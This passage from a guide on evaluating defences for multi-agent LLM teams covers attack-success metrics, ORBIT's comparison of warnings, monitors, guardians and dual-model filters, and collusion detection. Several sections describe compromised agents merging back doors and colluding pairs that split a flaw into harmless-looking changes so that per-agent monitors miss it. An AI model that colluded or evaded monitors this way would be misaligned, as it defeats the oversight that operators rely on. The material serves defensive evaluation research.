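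| Runs in which the lead merges the back door | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Other agents that approve it | 18 of 60 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| All agents that approve it, including the attacker | 28 of 70 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | 19 of 70 (27%) |
| Attacker's messages that win an approval | 18 of 150 (12%) | 18 of 150 (12%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

The scan stops every attack when success is counted by runs, while isolation stops none. Isolation does halve the number of agents persuaded, which the scan leaves unchanged. Isolation looks worse than no defence when success is measured per message, because it prevents many messages that would have failed anyway and so raises the success rate of the rest. An evaluator who wants to keep back doors out of the product should rank the defences by runs. The agent count is still useful, since a team full of persuaded agents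 may merge the next back door that passes the scan.

Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-run attack success rate", and stating exactly which event counts as success. The definition should also separate the attack's effect from ordinary mistakes. G-Safeguard's rate, for example, also counts ordinary mistakes. Running the same questions without an attacker would show how many agents would have been wrong anyway.

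### Would one agent fail in the same way?

An evaluator can test whether teamwork caused a failure by giving a single agent the same model, task, tools and hostile text, and measuring the same outcome. Of the 21 works in the audit that could have made this comparison, only six did.

| Attack succeeds against one agent | Attack succeeds against the team | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | The team inherits the model's weakness |
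| 10% | 40% | Interaction makes the weakness worse |
| 0% | 40% | The failure arises only when agents interact |
| 40% | 10% | Interaction protects the team |

The explanation determines what to fix. If the team merely inherits the weakness, a better filter between agents may not help much, and developers should start with the model or the text it reads.

The result also depends on the model. In ORBIT's tests with harmful browser tasks, the attack success rate for Qwen3-235B rose from 17 percent for a single agent to 36 percent for a star-shaped team. For GPT-5.4, it was 3 percent in both cases.

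Some failures, such as collusion, can't happen with a single agent. For these, the evaluator has to keep the team and change the relationship that might cause the failure, for example by closing the private channel between two agents. Yang and colleagues identified 36 works that needed this kind of comparison, and 12 of them made one. Some of the 36 are also among the 21.

### A minimum set of measures

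Six measures cover most of what a single success rate leaves out.

| Measure | What to count in the coding team |
|---|---|
| Clean performance | Attack-free tasks that the team completes correctly, with and without the defence |
| Accuracy under each fault | Tasks completed correctly with a planted attacker, an honest mistake, an occasional saboteur or a hostile web page, each reported separately |
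| False isolation by fault type | Share of each group of honest agents that the defence isolates |
| Time to detection | Tasks between the first hostile act and isolation, plus the share of attackers never caught |
| Spread | Other agents that repeat or act on the false claim after each round |
| Recovery after removal | Tasks completed correctly once the attacker is gone, compared with a team that nobody attacked |

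A measure of clean performance has to count only correct work. Xu and colleagues report a task completion rate, but it counts any run that produces a final output, right or wrong, so a defence could make every answer wrong and still score 100 percent.

Time to detection is easy to misread if it covers only the attackers the defence caught. A detector that catches two of ten attackers immediately and misses the rest has an average delay of zero. One that catches all ten after three tasks looks slower but is probably much more useful. Reporting the share of all attackers caught within one, five and twenty tasks avoids this problem.

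An alarm can also come too early. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) marks the step where a coding agent first breaks the rules, then measures how many of a detector's first alarms come within the next three steps. A detector with 847 fixed patterns flagged 86 percent of the rule-breaking runs, but only 23 percent of those alarms fell in that window, about the same as if they had been timed at random. More than three quarters came before the agent had broken any rules. The standard test would count such alarms as correct, because it labels a planted agent malicious from its first message. For a turncoat, the evaluator should count an alarm during the honest period as false.

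An alarm that depends on the final outcome comes too late to prevent it. Mohsin and Rahman showed that a simple check for votes for the colluders' option had an AUC of 99 percent after the vote but detected nothing before it. They recommend scoring a detector before the vote and on every attempt at collusion, including failed ones.

The final result of a run doesn't show how far an attack spread. Yang and colleagues note that a per-run success rate doesn't distinguish an attack that fails at the first agent from one that persuades several agents before being blocked. Twenty of the 44 works record full traces of the agents' actions, but only one of those includes an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Even a graph doesn't prove that one message caused a later action, but an evaluator can test that by replaying the run without the message.

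Isolating an attacker doesn't undo what it has already changed. False claims may remain in shared memory, and other agents may still hold passwords or permissions that the attacker passed on. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

To measure recovery, the evaluator can give the team a new set of ordinary tasks after the isolation. Suppose the coding team normally completes 80 percent of its tasks correctly, falls to 50 percent during an attack, and returns to 74 percent afterwards. It has recovered 24 of the 30 points it lost. The missing programmer may account for part of the remaining gap, so the evaluator should also test a team of six that nobody attacked. If that team scores 77 percent, about half of the remaining gap comes from having one fewer agent, and the rest probably comes from something the attacker left behind.

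## Assembling the test and comparing defences across it

A defence that stops one fault may do nothing about another, so to compare defences, an evaluator should run each one against every fault on the worksheet, using the same tasks. The results form a grid, with a row for each defence and a column for each fault. Published evaluations rarely come close to this. Of the 44 that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 test an attack or a failure, but only 16 of those also test a defence. The audit leaves out papers that propose a defence. Hagag and colleagues observe that these papers mostly test a single mechanism against a single type of attack, in an environment built for the purpose.

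### Filling in the grid

For the coding team, the columns could look like this:

| Column | What happens in the run | Main result to compare |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Seven honest agents do their usual work | Tasks completed, honest agents isolated |
| Honest error | One programmer has outdated documentation | Whether the error reaches the product, and whether the programmer stays in the team |
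| Planted attacker | One programmer tries throughout to get a back door merged | Runs in which the lead merges it |
| Intermittent compromise | The same programmer tries in 5 percent of its changes | Back doors merged per 100 changes, tasks until isolation |
| Adaptive attacker | The attacker revises the attack after each attempt | Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Collusion | Two programmers work together on a back door | Runs in which the lead merges it |
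| Mixture | An attacker supports a mistake the reviewer has already made | Tasks completed, compared with what the separate faults predict |

The rows should include the team without a defence, a simple safeguard such as a security scan before every merge, and the defences under comparison. A defence that takes more resources than the scan isn't worth using unless it performs better.

The tasks, models, topology, tools and definition of success should stay the same throughout. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one factor at a time and recording the model, execution settings, environment state and scoring software version for each run. The defence's threshold should also stay the same, because using a strict threshold for attacked runs and a lenient one for attack-free runs tests two different defences.

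It makes sense to fill in the no-defence row first. If an attack already fails there, the evaluator needs a stronger attack or a more vulnerable team.

The five single faults form ten possible pairs, which is usually too many to test. The most useful pairs to test are those in which one fault might worsen the other's effect. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the result with both faults present to a prediction from the single-fault columns. Suppose the team completes 80 percent of its tasks without a fault, 72 percent with an honest error and 64 percent with an attacker. The team keeps 90 percent of its normal performance with the error and 80 percent with the attacker, so if the two faults act independently, it should complete about 58 percent of its tasks with both (80 × 0.9 × 0.8). A result of 40 percent would mean that the faults make each other worse.

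### What ORBIT found

ORBIT comes closest to such a grid. Hagag and colleagues built this framework on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software. ORBIT splits an experiment into the team, the task, the attack, the defence, the order in which agents act, and the scoring, and researchers can change any one of these without changing the others.

In the main coding experiment, GPT-5.4 agents in a star topology fixed four reported issues in a shared copy of a real software project. In one condition, a single compromised agent also tried to add a security flaw. In another, two colluding agents each made a change that was harmless by itself, but the two changes together created a flaw.

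The researchers compared four defences. The warning adds a security notice to each agent's instructions. The monitor, a smaller model called GPT-5 Nano, rates how suspicious each message or tool call is on its own and blocks it if the score reaches 0.5 out of 1. The guardian does the same but also sees the agent's earlier actions. The dual-model defence uses a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever a tool returns before the agent sees it.

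The table gives the results with 95 percent intervals. There were 50 runs per cell, so the last column covers 200 issues.

| Defence | Lone compromised agent succeeds | Colluding pair succeeds | Issues fixed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% (58–83) | 30% (19–44) | 55.5% (47–64) |
| Warning | 64% (50–76) | 40% (28–54) | 62.5% (55–70) |
| Monitor | 12% (6–24) | 30% (19–44) | 52% (44–60) |
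| Guardian | 12% (6–24) | 34% (22–48) | 57.5% (49–66) |
| Dual-model | 48% (35–62) | 24% (14–37) | 46.5% (37–56) |

The monitor cut the lone agent's success by 60 percentage points (interval 46 to 74) but produced no measured change in the colluding pair's (interval from 14 points lower to 14 higher). The two effects differ by 60 points (interval 40 to 80), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A test with only a planted attacker would have ranked the monitor and the guardian far ahead of the other defences and not revealed their weakness against collusion.

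An attacker who can choose between the two attacks would work alone against the undefended team and succeed 72 percent of the time. Against the monitor, the same attacker would switch to collusion and succeed 30 percent of the time. The monitor's benefit is then 42 percentage points instead of 60, which is still large.

The dual-model defence may work better against the lone agent than the researchers suggest. They don't mark its result as significant, and its interval overlaps slightly with the undefended team's, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between two results is real. If the two cells are treated as separate samples, the 24-point drop has an interval of about 5 to 41 points, which excludes zero. The evidence is weaker after allowing for the eight comparisons in the two attack columns.

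Defences can also reduce the agents' performance when nobody attacks. The dual-model defence lowered the share of issues fixed by 9.2 points (interval 4.5 to 14), probably because the summaries leave out details the agents need. The monitor's false blocks affected 28 percent of attack-free runs. With the monitor, the share of issues fixed fell by 3.5 points, with an interval from 9 points lower to 2 points higher. This interval includes no change, but also a loss about as large as the one measured for the dual-model defence.

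Raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced false blocks from 27 to 3. It also raised the lone agent's success rate from 12 to 30 percent, so a reader needs both figures at the same threshold.

The warning worked much better against misuse, in which the user asks for something harmful. In browser tasks with Qwen3-235B, it cut the attack success rate from 36 percent (27 to 46) to 7 percent (3 to 14). The other defences cut it to 9 or 10 percent, so the results are too close to rank the defences. Against the lone compromised agent, the warning had no measurable effect. A warning can make an agent more likely to refuse a harmful request, but that doesn't help much when the agent's own instructions contain the harmful goal.

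The dual-model defence has a different gap. When users asked GPT-4o agents to write malware, the other three defences cut the success rate from 11 percent to zero, but the dual-model defence only cut it to 9 percent, because it cleans up what tools return and the harm here was in the user's request.

### What ORBIT leaves open

ORBIT's attacks are fixed, and Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they are. The comparison of defences also leaves several columns of the grid empty. It covers misuse, a lone compromised agent and collusion, but not honest mistakes or intermittent compromise, even though ORBIT can run tests without an attacker, including ones in which agents misbehave or fail to coordinate. The browser, malware and coding experiments each use a different model, so the difference between a drop from 36 to 7 percent in one and from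 72 to 64 percent in another can't be attributed to the threat alone.

A language model judged most of the outcomes, and it agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 sampled outcomes. Random errors of this size make differences between defences look slightly smaller than they are. Errors that occur more often with one defence could make a difference appear where there is none, so the human check should cover each defence separately.

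### Testing for collusion

Colluding agents can divide their work so that neither does anything suspicious alone. In ORBIT, the monitor intervened repeatedly against the lone agent but almost never when the pair colluded. The guardian's longer memory didn't help because the guardian tracks one agent at a time. Neither defence examined the agents' combined change, which a reviewer would do before a merge. This exposes a weakness in monitors that assess agents separately. A monitor that checks all the changes together might do better.

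The monitor's instructions may also have contributed. Hagag and colleagues list what the monitor and guardian should look for in injected instructions and compromised agents, but the list doesn't include collusion. An evaluator could test this by giving the monitor a description of collusion and repeating the runs.

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, analyses messages and actions together and measures them against a stated common objective. ORBIT borrows one of its tasks, in which developer agents divide up software tickets and ordinary software can calculate the best possible allocation. This allows the evaluator to score a run without a judge. The team's regret is

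(*R*\* − *R*) / *R*\*,

where *R*\* is the total reward from the best allocation and *R* is what the team achieved. The colluders' advantage is their average reward minus that of the honest agents.

In the ticket task, undefended colluders in a star topology earned 6.1 points less than honest agents on average (interval 0.5 to 11.8). With GPT-5.4, they earned 12.7 points less. Because collusion gave agents no advantage, the task can't be used to rank defences against it.

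A collusion test also needs honest agents that resemble colluders. Besides the refusers described earlier, Mohsin and Rahman included honest agents that coordinated through a private channel. Their rebuilt version of AcMAS flagged 76 percent of these, compared with 19 percent of ordinary honest agents. They also found that in 57 percent of collusion attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote. The best detector they could build using public positions caught only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

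Their strongest detector, which reads the model's internal activations, caught 86 percent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, but it did so mostly by recognising the instruction to collude. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, the detector's AUC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 100 to 61 percent. Another detector, trained on agents that had all received the same invitation and made their own choice, caught only 45 percent of attempts, but its result is better evidence that a detector can recognise the decision to collude.

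For the coding team, the evaluator could compare the colluding programmers with:

- two attackers that work separately;
- two honest programmers with a private channel;
- a programmer that receives an invitation to collude and refuses.

The evaluator needs logs of the agents' messages, their actions, and what they read from or write to shared memory. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends collecting all three by default.

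### How roles and topology change the result

The results in a grid may not hold if the team's structure changes. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to single agents and to teams that differed in roles, topology and memory. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task. Each team had four specialists. In a mesh, the agents communicate directly without a coordinator.

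| Structure | Browser tasks | Malware requests | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest structure for browser tasks but the safest team structure for the other two types of task. The desktop results are less certain because they come from only 44 harmful tasks, of which the single agent completed two and the chain completed seven.

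The division of roles mattered as well. In browser tasks, a coordinator with one general-purpose helper completed 5 percent of harmful requests, while a coordinator with two specialists completed 38 percent. The team with specialists also did slightly better than a single agent on harmless tasks (95 against 93 percent), so a test of ordinary performance would have favoured the riskier design. One likely explanation is that a specialist told only to click a button or fill in a field can't see the harmful purpose, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

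For malware requests, giving every agent the full shared history raised harmful completions from 17.5 to 23.8 percent in the star topology but lowered them from 20.6 to 15 percent in the mesh.

Stronger models were much less sensitive to structure. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks under any role structure the researchers tried. The study covers only misuse and tests no dedicated defences, so it can't show whether the monitor's advantage in ORBIT would hold in a chain. An evaluator should run the grid on the team as deployed, and repeat the most important cells whenever someone adds an agent, splits a role or changes who can message whom.

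### Choosing weights for the faults

Developers may want to average the columns into one score, but the average depends on how common each fault is. In ORBIT's coding results, the lone agent succeeded in 12 percent of runs against the monitor and 48 percent against the dual-model defence. The colluding pair succeeded in 30 and 24 percent. If a share *w* of attacks comes from lone agents and the rest from colluding pairs, the overall success rates in percent are

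monitor: 12*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 − 18*w*

dual-model: 48*w* + 24(1 − *w*) = 24 + 24*w*.

The two defences tie when 42*w* = 6, or *w* = 1/7, which means about 14 percent of attacks come from a lone agent and 86 percent from colluding pairs.

| Share of attacks by a lone agent | Attacks that succeed against the monitor | Attacks that succeed against the dual-model defence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 48% |
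| 50% | 21% | 36% |
| 14% | 27% | 27% |
| 0% | 30% | 24% |

The tie depends on the 6-point difference in the collusion column, which could easily be noise. If the two cells are treated as separate samples, the dual-model defence could plausibly be anywhere from 23 points better to 11 points worse than the monitor against collusion. If it is 23 points better, the two defences tie when about 39 percent of attackers work alone. If there is no real difference, the dual-model defence never does better overall than the monitor as long as some attackers work alone.

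An evaluator should therefore report each fault separately and show any overall score for a range of weights, so that readers can apply the weights that fit their own system. Weights based on past attacks may go out of date once a defence is in place, because attackers can switch to whatever it handles worst. If they always do, only the defence's worst column matters, which is 30 percent for the monitor and 48 percent for the dual-model defence.

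A weighted attack rate also leaves out how much a defence disrupts ordinary work. Suppose every attack is collusion, which favours the dual-model defence, and one run in 100 is attacked. Over 10,000 runs with four issues each, ORBIT's estimates imply that the dual-model defence would stop six more attacks than the monitor but fix about 2,200 fewer issues, or roughly 360 for each extra attack stopped. That might be worthwhile for software that controls a power station but probably not for an internal dashboard.

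### How many runs each cell needs

To detect a difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in separate sets of runs, each cell needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does.

For 24 and 30 percent, this gives 7.84 × 0.3924 / 0.0036, or about 855 runs per cell, compared with ORBIT's 50. Larger differences need fewer runs, about 290 to separate 20 from 30 percent and fewer than ten to separate 12 from 72 percent.

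Hagag and colleagues spent an average of about $41 on a 50-run cell with the monitor. At that price, an 855-run cell would cost about $700. A grid with five defences (counting "none") and seven columns would cost about $1,400 with 50 runs per cell and $24,000 with 855, not counting an adaptive attacker's extra attempts. It is sensible to run the whole grid at the smaller size, then add runs to the few cells on which the choice between the leading defences depends.

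Using the same tasks in both cells further reduces the number of runs needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall averages. ORBIT did this for the dual-model defence and the undefended team, whose collusion rates were also 24 and 30 percent. The interval for the difference ran from 18 points lower with the defence to 6 points higher, which suggests that outcomes differed on about nine of the 50 tasks. If that proportion held in a larger test, about 385 runs per cell would be enough.

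Averaging several runs of each task can also reveal much smaller differences between defences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the randomness in a model's answers to one question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. But running 50 tasks ten times each does not produce 500 independent tasks, and the confidence interval has to reflect that.

A large grid will also produce some false discoveries. Comparing each of four defences with no defence in seven columns takes 28 tests. Even if no defence had any effect, one or two tests would be expected to look significant at the 5 percent level. When *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analysed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models weren't significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Evaluators can limit this problem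 by choosing the main comparisons before they see the results.

### A precedent from federated learning

Research on federated learning shows how realistic assumptions can change which defences seem necessary. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model. Each device calculates an update from its own data and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send updates that damage the model. Researchers responded with elaborate methods for filtering updates, and typically tested them against attackers who controlled 20 to 50 percent of the devices.

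In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimated how many devices an attacker could realistically control. Controlling 25 percent of a keyboard app's billion installations would mean controlling 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at about 0.1 percent of devices for an attacker who only corrupts the data on them, and 0.01 percent for one who breaks into the devices and alters the updates directly. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share, but could probably also control the server, which calls for a different threat model.

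With these shares, even the best attacks lowered accuracy by no more than about one percentage point when the server combined updates with a robust method. A simple cap on the size of each update worked as well as the more computationally demanding filters. Shejwalkar and colleagues had also designed stronger attacks than earlier work used, so their attacker was not weaker in every respect.

Much of the protection came from how the server selects devices. If it picks 50 devices per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker when 0.01 percent of all devices are compromised, but nearly every round does when 25 percent are.

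The researchers also claim that plain averaging, with no defence at all, is highly robust when the attacker controls a realistic share of the devices. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the simple cap, because their figures seem to conflict. The introduction gives a drop from 83.4 to 73.4 percent on one dataset when the attacker controls 0.01 percent of the devices, but a later section gives a loss of about 2 points for what appears to be the same condition.

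These percentages don't transfer to the coding team, where one compromised agent is already 14 percent of the members. The study also excluded back doors, which are the main concern there. But an evaluator can apply the same method by working out what it would cost an attacker to control one, two or three agents, then testing whether an elaborate defence still beats a security scan at the shares an attacker could afford.

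### A checklist for published claims

1. **Threat:** Which fault did the researchers test, and what access, knowledge, budget and persistence did the attacker have?
2. **Room to improve:** How often did the attack succeed without a defence?
3. **Shortcuts:** Could a detector have succeeded by recognising the attacker's style or instructions? Look for a crude classifier, or for agents that received the instructions and refused.
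4. **Honest agents:** Did the test include attack-free runs and honest mistakes, and how often did the defence isolate agents that were right?
5. **Adaptation:** Could the attacker respond to the defence, and how many attempts did it get?
6. **Comparison:** Did every defence face the same tasks, models and topology, with one threshold throughout? Was there a cheap safeguard among them?
7. **Uncertainty:** Is there an interval for the difference between defences, based on enough separate tasks?
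8. **Weights:** Would the same defence still win with a different mix of faults, or against an attacker who chooses its weakest column?
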